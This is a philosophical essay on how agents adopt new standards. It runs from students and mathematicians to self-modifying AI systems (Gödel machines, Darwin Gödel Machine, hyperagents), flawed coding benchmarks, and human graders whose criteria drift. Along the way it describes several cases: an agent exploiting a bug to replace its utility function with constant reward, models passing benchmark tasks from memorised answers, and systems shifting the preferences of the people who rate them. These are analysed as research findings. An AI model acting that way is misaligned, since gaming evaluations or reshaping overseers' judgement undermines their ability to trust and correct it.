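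The student in Callard's own example hardly enjoys music and keeps going with the help of chocolate. Wolfson can explain her persistence too, though less flatteringly, by her belief that music is valuable and her guilt about not appreciating it. She already has this strong motive, but it concerns herself more than music. He thinks neither story needs a reason that the student will grasp only in the future. In his view, the near side of a proleptic reason is simply a reason she has, and the far side is a reason she doesn't have.

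Callard anticipated part of this objection in 2017. She imagined a critic who says that a weak appreciation of music explains the student's progress just as a firm commitment to hospitality explained Callard's own return to meat. She answered that an aspirant stands on her early appreciation as one stands on "the spongy mud of a swamp". She recognised that this metaphor would not persuade the critic, so she offered undergraduates as a clearer case. A student who has never heard of philosophy can't have come to college out of a weak love of it. Wolfson could reply that the student's interest begins when she encounters the subject, since he thinks such interests always start with something outside the person. Callard herself says that aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over it.

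They disagree less than Wolfson's tone suggests. Both allow that a student can have a partial grasp of music's value, know that it is partial, and hope for better reasons later. Wolfson seems right that this doesn't require a new kind of reason. But even on his account, the student relies on an incomplete grasp of a new value to judge that it is worth pursuing, which the original argument said was impossible. What we call her reason doesn't settle whether that judgement is reliable.

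Katsafanas reaches a similar conclusion from his own experience of running. He used to hate it, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept going, it became easier, he discovered pleasures he hadn't noticed before, and he came to love running itself. He had enough reason to run at every stage, although the reasons changed. Callard could call this self-cultivation, because Katsafanas at first ran for things he already valued. But he still ended up with a new value, and he asks why the music student should be any different.

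He also doubts that mixed motives call for a special kind of reason. A skilled athlete wants to win, but he also wants opponents who might beat him. Neither wish on its own explains whom he chooses to play, but the combination isn't mysterious. People also often understand their goals only in part. A man who argues with a friend about who was at fault may not realise that he is also jealous. If he still acts for a reason, so does a student who can't say much about the value of music.

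Thomason is more sympathetic to Callard but asks how anyone can recognise an aspirant. A woman who takes up yoga may not know whether she is starting to feel relaxed or only telling herself so, and her friends may suspect that she mainly wants to look healthy. Callard distinguishes pretending from trying, but she also says aspirants sometimes pretend, even to themselves, to enjoy what they are doing. The woman may learn later whether she was trying or pretending, but she has to decide now whether to continue.

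### The apprentice gangster

A boy who wants to become a gangster seems to be in much the same position as Gina. Callard denies that he can aspire to it, because aspiring is a way of learning about value and "you cannot learn what is not the case". She thinks he must really be ambitious for wealth or power, which he already understands.

Thomason worries that this is too moralistic about what is valuable. Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, and the musicians could work towards that by turning up their amplifiers and practising to play faster. It is hard to say what is good about being the dirtiest band, but Thomason thinks it is worth trying. Wolfson adds that gangsters do have values in one sense, since they organise their lives around things like their code of silence, whether or not the code is good.

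Suppose the boy doesn't care much about money. He has glimpsed something in the older men's loyalty and composure that he can't put into words. He would turn down an easier way to get rich, he is ashamed of being squeamish, and he relies on one of the men to tell him when he has handled something well. Every month he understands better what they admire in each other. Callard can refuse to call this aspiration, just as we refuse to say that somebody "learned" that the earth is flat. But the boy can't use her definition to tell whether he is aspiring, because he would first have to know whether the value is real. In her 2017 paper, Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. That is fair when explaining how people improve themselves, but not when asking whether a new standard would be an improvement.

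### Learning what counts as a proof

Nora begins a mathematics degree believing that a good picture can prove a claim. Her lecturer asks for a proof that a continuous function which is negative at 1 and positive at 2 must be zero somewhere in between. Nora writes that an unbroken line can't get from below the axis to above it without crossing. The lecturer writes "Why not?" in the margin. Nora can't see what is missing. But she wants a good mark and suspects the lecturer isn't just being fussy, so she imitates the textbook's proof without seeing its point.

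A few weeks later, Nora learns about the function *x*² − 2 on the rational numbers, which are the whole numbers and fractions. Its value is −1 at *x* = 1 and 2 at *x* = 2. It is continuous, and its graph looks unbroken on any screen, but it is never zero, because no rational number has a square of 2. Her argument from the picture would apply equally well to this function and give a false answer. A proof must therefore use some fact about the real numbers that isn't true of the rationals, and she goes back to the textbook to find the line where it does. By her second year she is finding such gaps in her own work before the lecturer does.

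In Callard's terms, Nora's reason had the mark on its near side and the value she now sees in a rigorous proof on its far side. Before she could see that value, she had her marks, some trust in the lecturer, textbook proofs to copy, and her old wish not to believe anything false.

Nora could instead have joined a bad department, where a proof counts as rigorous if every line cites a theorem from the professor's book, whether or not the theorem applies. She would again start out confused, copy the approved style, learn to predict the professor's objections, and start finding other people's proofs sloppy. Her marks and growing skill would be just as encouraging as in the good department. But she could cite the theorem about crossing the axis to "prove" that *x*² − 2 is zero at some rational number, and she could recognise that as false from an argument she had accepted at school. She would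 realise that something was wrong only because of her old wish to avoid false beliefs.

Callard's account explains why it was reasonable for Nora to continue during the weeks before she saw the point. If she had insisted on understanding the standard first, she might never have learned enough to understand it. But the same reasoning would also have kept her going for those weeks in the bad department.

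A counterexample can't settle every choice between standards of proof. One proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational uses the number *s*, which is √2 raised to the power √2. If *s* is rational, it is an example. If *s* is irrational, then *s* raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals √2 squared, which is 2. Most mathematicians accept this proof, although it doesn't show which of the two examples is right. Constructive mathematicians, who accept that something exists only if they have a way to find it, reject the proof as it stands.

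Suppose Nora studies with mathematicians who accept the proof, and her twin sister studies with constructive mathematicians. Nora learns to find the argument elegant, while her sister learns to find it evasive. Each began by repeating her teachers' reasons without really understanding them, and each can now explain those reasons well. Neither can show by calculation that the other's standard leads to a false result. Their progress is good evidence that both standards have a point that a beginner can't see. But it can't show which standard mathematicians should use to decide what to accept, because it supports both equally.

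The twins also had teachers. Katsafanas observes that Callard's aspirants always pursue something that other people already value, so they have someone to imitate. The first mathematicians to adopt a new standard of proof have no experienced users to tell them whether to try harder or give up. They can check its early results against what they already accept. Beyond that, they have only their own sense that they have glimpsed something worth learning. The apprentice gangster had the same sense, so it doesn't establish that the new standard is worth adopting.

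## Can an AI system assess a change to its own evaluation criterion?

Unlike the first mathematicians to adopt a new standard of proof, an AI system could copy itself, give the copy the new standard and see what happens. But it would still need a way to judge how well the copy did, and that may be what it is considering changing. To analyse this problem, Koch divides a system into three parts: rules that govern what it does, mechanisms that change the rules, and an evaluation criterion that selects which changes to keep.

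A hypothetical program, the auditor, looks for security holes in other people's software. Its rules are a list of suspicious patterns to search for, and its mechanism is a routine that writes new patterns and deletes old ones. Its criterion is a score, with one point for each real hole it reports and minus four for each false alarm. It keeps a new pattern if the score goes up.

Koch sorts what such a system can do into four regimes, by the deepest part that changes:

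- *Fixed*: the auditor checks a library and changes nothing about how it works.
- *Local*: it changes a low-level rule, such as one of its patterns.
- *Structural*: it changes a rule that controls other rules, or a mechanism, such as the routine that writes the patterns.
- *Evaluative*: it changes the criterion, for instance by cutting the penalty for a false alarm from four points to one.

Only changes that the system itself produces count as self-modification. Training a language model on people's ratings doesn't count, because engineers make the change. One could treat the model and the training software as a single system that changes itself, but Koch points out that this is a claim about a different system. He also distinguishes how deep a change is from how well the system understands it. A program can alter something deep in its own workings without representing what it is altering.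 If it changed its evaluation criterion this way, it would not have assessed the change.

### What has to stay the same during a judgement

The auditor can't compare the two penalties if the scoring changes halfway through, so Koch concludes that any determinate selection needs some criterion that stays stable while the selection lasts. Nothing in the system has to be permanent, though. The auditor could use the four-point penalty to approve the one-point penalty in the morning, then use the one-point penalty to approve new patterns in the afternoon. Each approval would still be relative to whatever stayed the same while it was made.

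Koch describes three ways a criterion can change. The environment may shift it without anyone deciding to, as when a program automatically lowers a penalty after complaints about missed holes. Like Paul's prospective parent, a system may commit itself to an experience without knowing what it will prefer afterwards. Or a system that can be copied may test the change on an isolated copy and judge the result by its existing criterion.

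He finds no uncontroversial example of an existing AI system that revises its own evaluation criterion. Usually the designers make such revisions, or the system makes them under a further criterion that stays fixed. He is also cautious about claiming that people revise their own criteria. A patient who stops believing that worrying protects her has changed her criterion only if she was using that belief to decide which other changes to make.

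Clear examples may be scarce partly because anyone can redescribe them, as with the referee who let a computer do one multiplication. If the auditor lowers its penalty after complaints, a sceptic can say that its real criterion was always to minimise complaints and that the penalty was only a rule. The supposed deeper criterion counts only if it helped produce the change. It did if the program records complaints and adjusts the penalty to reduce them, but not if someone thought of it afterwards to explain the change.

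### A machine that must prove its improvements

The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a system on paper that may rewrite any of its software. It starts with one program for dealing with the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

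expected utility if the machine makes the rewrite now > expected utility if it carries on as it is

When the machine finds a proof that making a rewrite has higher utility than carrying on without it, it makes the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher. The utility of carrying on includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement when waiting would be better. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite it makes is optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new version.

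The machine may also rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. Suppose the auditor works this way and expects 100 doubtful leads, each with a 60% chance of being a real hole. With its present penalty of four, reporting a lead is worth 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 on average, so the auditor reports none. With a penalty of one, a report would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it would report them all. Judged by its present function, it would expect to lose 100 points on those reports, so it refuses to lower the penalty.

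Suppose a customer offers the auditor 500 easy leads, each 98% certain, if it lowers the penalty from four points to one. Each lead is worth 0.98 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.9 points by the present function, or 450 in total. That outweighs the 100 points the auditor will lose on doubtful leads, so it should accept. It then has a proof that the change is worthwhile, but the proof depends on the customer's offer and doesn't show whether one point is a better penalty than four. The auditor won't change back after the extra work either, because under its new function it gains 0.2 points for each remaining doubtful lead it reports and nothing for each one it doesn't.

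Some changes would also end the machine's ability to reconsider. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever. In such an environment, it may delete its proof searcher to save time.

### Judging future goals by present ones

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result without requiring proofs. An agent that looks ahead and evaluates its options by its present utility function will not choose to change that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this holds. In its model, an agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step.

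They give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.5 per step from playing on, and counts each step for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Playing on is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it uses the bug, it will stop playing chess and, we assume, earn no further reward.

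Suppose an agent foresees that using the bug will lead it to stop playing. If it judges by its present function, it expects 5 from leaving the bug alone and 0 from using it, so it leaves the bug alone. If it judges the future by the function it will have then, it expects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from using the bug, which is more than 5, so it uses the bug. An agent that judges by its present function but doesn't foresee that it will stop playing expects 5 either way, so it could use the bug for a trivial reason.

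Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and evaluates them by its current utility function. They prove that every optimal policy for such an agent leaves its behaviour essentially unmodified, though the agent may still accept changes such as a faster way of computing the same decisions. The agent rates its current utility function best because it uses that function to do the rating, just as a coherent reasoner rates her own probabilities above a rival's.

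That is reassuring if the designers chose the right function. If they set the auditor's penalty at four by mistake, the same property makes the auditor treat a correction to one as a loss. They could instead have told it to learn which penalty its customers prefer and use that. It could then move from four to one without changing its utility function. But it could only use that same function to judge whether its customers' preferences are the right thing to follow.

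### The difficulty of trusting an equal

A system has trouble certifying even a replacement that has the same criterion. Suppose the auditor also repairs the holes it finds, and is preparing to hand over to a new version with the same goal and axioms. The new version will work on software the old one has never examined.

1. The new version will install a patch only if it has proved from the axioms that the patch is safe.
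2. Before handing over, the old version wants to prove that every patch the new version installs will be safe.
3. It therefore has to get from "the axioms prove that this patch is safe" to "this patch is safe".
4. It doesn't know which patches will come up, so it needs that step for all of them, including patches it has never examined.
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic prove "if these axioms prove S, then S", they also prove S.
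6. So if the old version could take the step for every patch, its axioms would prove every patch safe, including one that wipes the disk.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Call the axioms T, and take a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then S". Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two results it can prove S. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". Suppose T also proves "if T proves S, then S". These two results imply "if T proves L, then S", which amounts to L. So T proves L, and therefore S.

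Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described this difficulty for self-modifying AI in 2013, called it the Löbian obstacle. One way around it is to give the old version an extra axiom stating that anything the original axioms prove is true. The old version can then approve a successor that has only the original axioms, but that successor is weaker and can't approve a successor as strong as itself. A system that starts with ten such extra axioms, each stating that anything provable from the axioms before it is true, can go through ten replacements before it runs out.

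A system can check a particular patch, or prove that a program applies the rules of logic correctly, but it can't prove that everything it could ever derive from its own axioms is true. This limits Schmidhuber's machine. He answers the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive by saying that a proof for one rewrite covers all the rewrites that follow from it. But the machine may be unable to find that proof when it would have to assume that the successor's proofs can be trusted. Schmidhuber accepts in general that the machine must pass over any improvement it can't prove useful.

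Mathematicians are in the same position with their own axioms. They trust the axioms partly because they find them plausible and partly because a century of use has produced no contradiction. An AI system could rely on the same sort of evidence, but that evidence would be a record of past results instead of a proof.

### Test scores instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that relies on results rather than proof, because they think it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent can edit its own code, but the language model stays the same throughout.

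In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which creates a new agent. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well. An agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

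After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20%. In a separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose between them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents. The archive let the system build on these agents despite their lower scores. A machine that must prove a change is an improvement before making it could have done the same only by proving in advance that the change would lead to better results later.

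Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks, the rule for selecting parents and the conditions for entering the archive, and the system can't change any of them. Koch therefore classes the system as structural change with a criterion set from outside. If the tests are faulty, nothing in the loop can correct them. Zhang and colleagues warn that selecting only for benchmark performance could introduce security holes, and that if the benchmark leaves out something people care about, the problem could get worse with each generation.

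They also partially checked the criterion by testing each run's best agent on the other benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original agent. So some of what the system learned was useful beyond the test used to select it, though how much seems to have depended on the test.

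### Systems that rewrite their own way of improving

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure produces the instructions for what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent combines the program that does a task with the program that rewrites it, and can change both. This matters most outside coding, because getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

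One of their tasks was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The first agent scored 0, partly because it didn't give its answers in the required format. After 100 rounds, the typical best agent got 71% right on papers that weren't used to select it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, with its instructions adapted to the task by hand, got 59% right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

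The best agents had written themselves checklists and decision rules for judging papers. In Koch's terms, these are rules for doing the task, although writing them looks like an AI system revising its own grading rubric. The criterion for keeping a rubric was always agreement with the conferences' decisions. A rubric would have lost points for recognising good papers that reviewers had wrongly rejected.

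Hyperagents seem to make structural changes. Under a test Koch proposes, a structural change should alter how a system learns new tasks, while a local change should alter only its performance. Zhang and colleagues effectively ran this test. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper reviews and robot training, froze the part that makes improvements, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a program for grading Olympiad mathematics. The original agent's improving part typically made no gains, while those of the evolved agents made substantial ones.

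In the main experiments, researchers also fixed the rule for choosing which agents to build on. In preliminary experiments, they let the system improve that rule. This is closer to an evaluative change, because the rule helps determine which modifications later agents build on. But the rule still uses the benchmark scores without assessing them.

Other recent systems differ in what they can rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds itself new tools while it is working on a software problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose search is guided by a measure of how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places another system, Gödel Agent, alongside hyperagents because it too can edit its procedure for improving itself. Koch's scheme might classify them like this:

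| System | What it can rewrite | What selects the changes | Deepest regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (on paper) | All its software, including its utility function | Proof by the present utility function | Evaluative |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent | Benchmarks chosen by researchers | Structural |
| Hyperagents | The agent and its procedure for improving | Benchmarks chosen by researchers | Structural |
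| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent | A measure of its descendants, designed by researchers | Structural |

Only one entry reaches the evaluative regime, and nobody has built it in full. Even there, a new evaluation function must meet the standard set by the old one.

### When a system disagrees with its own assessment

A system might discover a fault in its criterion by noticing that the criterion conflicts with its other judgements. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that such a conflict doesn't show whether to correct the criterion or the other judgements. In his main example, an AI agent examines a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that attackers can exploit one of its functions. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, though it can't find a specific mistake. The warning happens to be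 wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its own conclusions accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the function is vulnerable.

In another example, an agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries in the ledger share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the agent rightly judges the conclusion unjustified, but keeps it anyway. Both agents believe something they judge unjustified. A designer should make the agent checking invoices drop its conclusion, but doing the same to the agent checking the library would discard a correct finding.

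Agolli argues that an agent can do better than always obeying its self-assessment, even when that self-assessment has a good record. In an imaginary thousand cases, an agent has received a warning about its reasoning, which was sound in 100 cases and defective in 900. The agent has an internal signal that its self-assessment can't consult, and it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, which happens in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones. If keeping a sound conclusion earns one point and keeping a defective one loses one, the agent scores 50. Obeying every warning would mean giving up every conclusion, for a score of 0.

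The self-assessment provides some independent information and is right in 920 of the thousand cases. But it rejects 101 of the conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those are sound. Giving it a veto would leave the agent with 38 sound conclusions and one defective one, and the agent's score would fall to 37. A judge with an excellent overall record can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where its verdict would change the outcome.

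Agolli proposes a principle he calls Comparative Authority. When an agent's self-assessment rejects a conclusion that the agent keeps, that is a reason to investigate the conclusion, but not automatically to withdraw it. The self-assessment should be able to force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this makes the agent better at telling sound from defective reasoning in the cases at issue. He also warns against simply training the agent's conclusions and self-assessment to agree, because the self-assessment might learn to approve whatever the agent already believes.

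This is a sensible way to treat two fallible judges, but someone still has to decide how bad a mistake is. Agolli says that his example counts both kinds of case equally. If keeping a defective conclusion lost the agent 1.5 points instead of one, it would score 95 − 1.5 × 45 = 27.5 without the veto and 38 − 1.5 = 36.5 with it, so the veto would be the better choice on the same record. Evidence can show how often each judge is right, but the choice between them also depends on how much weight error gets relative to truth, which may be what the system is reconsidering.

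Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system is built like the agent in his example. He cites a study in which a classifier that read a model's internal states detected the model's errors better than the model did when asked. The classifier scored 0.85 and the model scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5. But the study measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and it didn't show that the model used the information in its internal states to decide which answers to keep.

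### Trying the change on a copy

An AI system that changes its values can keep its old self to judge the result, which a person can't do. Suppose the auditor makes a copy of itself with a penalty of one and gives both versions the same software to examine in isolation. Engineers then try to exploit each reported hole to see whether it is real.

| | Real holes | False alarms | Score with a penalty of four | Score with a penalty of one |
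|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 2 | 22 | 28 |
| Copy | 50 | 15 | −10 | 35 |

The original and the copy each win by their own criterion. Their assessments agree on every fact in the table, so repeating the trial wouldn't resolve their disagreement over which is better.

Suppose instead that the copy had found the same 50 holes with only five false alarms. With a penalty of four, it would have scored 30, beating the original's 22. Perhaps the original was so cautious about false alarms that it dropped promising leads before checking them properly. Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that foresees all the consequences of its choices. Such an agent would have known this already, but a real system may need a trial to find out. Even so, the original would mainly have learned to follow up more leads. If it could do that while keeping its penalty of four, it would have no reason yet to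 change its criterion.

Copies also let the auditor test how much weight to give a system's approval of itself, an experiment nobody could run on prospective parents. The auditor could make further copies with penalties of zero, ten and a hundred, let each work for a while, and ask each whether it would go back to four. If they all prefer the penalty they were given, the first copy's satisfaction with a penalty of one is no evidence for it.

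Koch notes that a trial's value is limited by the isolated environment and the criterion used to judge it. A week of tests might miss an effect that takes a year to appear, such as programmers no longer reading the reports because so many are false alarms. A longer trial could reveal that, but only if someone thought it worth measuring.

The engineers could also score the trial in dollars instead of using either penalty. Say a missed hole costs customers $30,000 on average and a false alarm costs $2,000 of a programmer's time. In the table, the copy finds 20 more holes than the original, which saves $600,000, and raises 13 more false alarms, which cost $26,000, for a net saving of $574,000. If the designers chose four points as a rough guess at these costs, the trial shows that they guessed badly, and they can correct the penalty without changing their aim. But they may have chosen it because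 they think it wrong to accuse a programmer of a mistake she didn't make, whatever the accusation costs. They would then have to decide whether keeping their standard is worth giving up the $574,000.

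## Can human overseers assess standards they do not yet hold?

The engineers who tried the auditor's lower penalty on a copy could judge it by a standard they already held, the cost to customers, before deciding. Overseers won't always have a standard that fits. An AI system may propose one that is unacceptable by their current standard, or their standard may shift as they work with the system, even though nobody has proposed a change. In that case, an overseer may not realize there is anything to decide, because she may think she is still applying her old standard.

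### Correct answers that the test rejected

The coding benchmark SWE-bench, which the Darwin Gödel Machine used to select its agents, dates from 2023. Each problem is a bug that programmers reported and fixed in an open-source project. A model reads the bug report and writes its own fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. Some of those tests rejected good fixes, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents these 500 as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems.

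They were still not reliable enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems, about 82, had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description. A model could repair the program correctly and still fail because it had given the function a different name.

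Suppose the model had protested that overseers should accept any repair that meets the request in the report. The repair would still fail by the official standard, and the protest would count as an excuse. But an engineer could run the repaired program and see whether it works. She wouldn't need to trust the model or learn a new idea of good code, because she already knows what the tests were for.

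Judged by the same purpose, the benchmark also had the opposite fault, because models could pass by remembering answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems, so each had probably seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, along with the software release that introduced it. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems without remembering the answers, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so any large further gain would have had to come partly from memory.

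OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and human engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

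Both versions of the benchmark failed to serve its purpose, which did not change between February and July. OpenAI still recommended a poor replacement, because knowing the purpose was not enough to reveal the flaws without someone reading the tasks.

AI systems helped with the reading. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the original repair before looking at the system's analysis. This seems a good precaution, because the engineers were stricter. They named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. But they reviewed only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

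### When the purpose is in dispute

Even a coding benchmark can have more than one purpose. OpenAI also used the scores to judge how well its models could act on their own, as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants a warning of danger should worry most about tests that reject good repairs, because they make a model look weaker than it is, while a buyer of a programming assistant should worry most about memorised answers. Both would be glad to see either fault removed, and would disagree only about a change that reduced one fault and increased the other, as people with different values of *w* disagree about standards of proof.

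In philosophy, the two sides can disagree about the purpose of the field itself. A system that evaluates ethical arguments might advise its overseers to stop treating intuitions about particular cases as evidence. One overseer rejects a simple principle because it would allow a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. The system replies that such reactions vary with the wording of the case and the culture of the person asked. The overseer thinks moral philosophy should explain our firmest convictions, so a theory that contradicts them has failed. The system treats moral philosophy as a search for principles that hold regardless of what anyone feels. They can't settle the dispute by running a repaired program, and each side can explain why the other's standard is misleading.

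She can still look for an inconsistency in the system's case for its principle. Perhaps that case rests on an intuition, such as that suffering is bad whoever suffers it. The system would then need to explain why that intuition counts and hers doesn't. Taylor recommended this kind of argument, which starts from what the other side already accepts. But the system may have a good answer. She would then understand its reasons without finding them sufficient, and with no further test to apply, she could reasonably refuse the new standard and be wrong.

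Most standards that models propose today probably do not reflect superior insight. *RubricBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which two experienced annotators used written criteria to compare pairs of answers in 100 cases. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61% of the time with criteria written by Google's model Gemini, when guessing would give about 50%. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge also fell, from 83% with the human criteria to 54% with the model-written ones. In one failure, the model-written criteria put literal obedience to an instruction above safety and so favoured content that broke the rules.

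The experiment scored answers against the ones people had marked as right, so criteria that improved on human judgement would also have lost points. The result is strong evidence that the model failed to work out what people wanted, but weaker evidence that its criteria were worse. The safety example suggests that at least some of them were.

### People whose criteria change as they grade

An overseer's standard can also change when nobody has proposed a new one. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners chose criteria, graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and saw how well the checks matched their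 grades, thinking aloud for up to 40 minutes.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant, unsure whether to allow names taken from hashtags, said "it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They describe a circle in which people need criteria to grade outputs but must grade outputs to learn what their criteria are.

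Adding a criterion looks like what medical researchers did when they learned about the placebo effect. The graders saw something that was bad by standards they already held and wrote a rule against it. Changing "all" to "most" is harder to assess. Perhaps the graders realised that one common noun does little harm, or perhaps they had got used to a mediocre model. One could find out by showing them outputs from a better model and asking whether they still thought "most" was good enough.

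Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs being judged. They compare the graders to court judges, whose standards are never finished because new cases keep arriving. The comparison fits the graders who added criteria, but not any who loosened a criterion because the outputs kept failing it.

Nine volunteers using one tool for less than an hour can't show how common this is, but later work has found the same thing. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used the services of either profession. Each wrote criteria for answers to three questions, first from the question alone and again after reading three model-written answers. Five language models did the same. The specialists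 used the second round partly to correct mistakes. One dietitian, for example, ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. But all three groups also added criteria for things the answers already did, such as using bullet points or sounding encouraging. The language models only described what was there and added no criteria for anything missing or wrong.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether to call this drift or overfitting. They advise having specialists write detailed criteria before seeing any output. This gives overseers a record of what they wanted at the start, but they can't use it to tell which later departures were improvements, since the ban on the paleo diet was a departure too.

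Practice may not make overseers better judges either. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who assessed a chatbot over two rounds grew familiar with the criteria but did not necessarily become more accurate. They also tended to trust an answer more if it listed several references.

### One idea, rated twice

A grader's marks can go up because the work has improved or because the grader has become more generous. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, separated the two by having people rate the same idea twice. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a set of seven research ideas and then, typically about three weeks later, a second set of seven. Each set had six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, and the researchers didn't know that they would see it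 again.

Between the rounds, the team adjusted the system to match each researcher's first ratings. Its ideas then scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the repeated idea, which nobody had improved, scored 0.44 points higher. After the team subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the system's ideas scored about 0.16 points lower than before, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

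The title is stronger than the data justify. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 1.01, so the researchers as a group may not have become more generous. The study does show that individuals were inconsistent. A single person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed. Over the three weeks, there was also no significant change in how much weight people gave to originality, clarity and the other qualities they rated.

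An overseer can catch herself becoming more lenient by mixing a few cases she has already marked in with the new ones. If she gives an old case a different mark, she knows that her judgment of it has changed, but not why. She may have been careless the first time, or she may have noticed a fault the second time that she had missed before.

### Which of a person's preferences should a system serve?

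So far the graders' standards moved by accident. A system that earns its reward from people's approval may do better by moving them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical model of this. In the usual model of a decision-maker, each action *a* takes the world from one state, *s*, to another, *s*′, and a single function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues write the score as

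*R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same step may therefore get one score from the person as she is and another from the person she could become. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best by every scoring function that the person could come to have.

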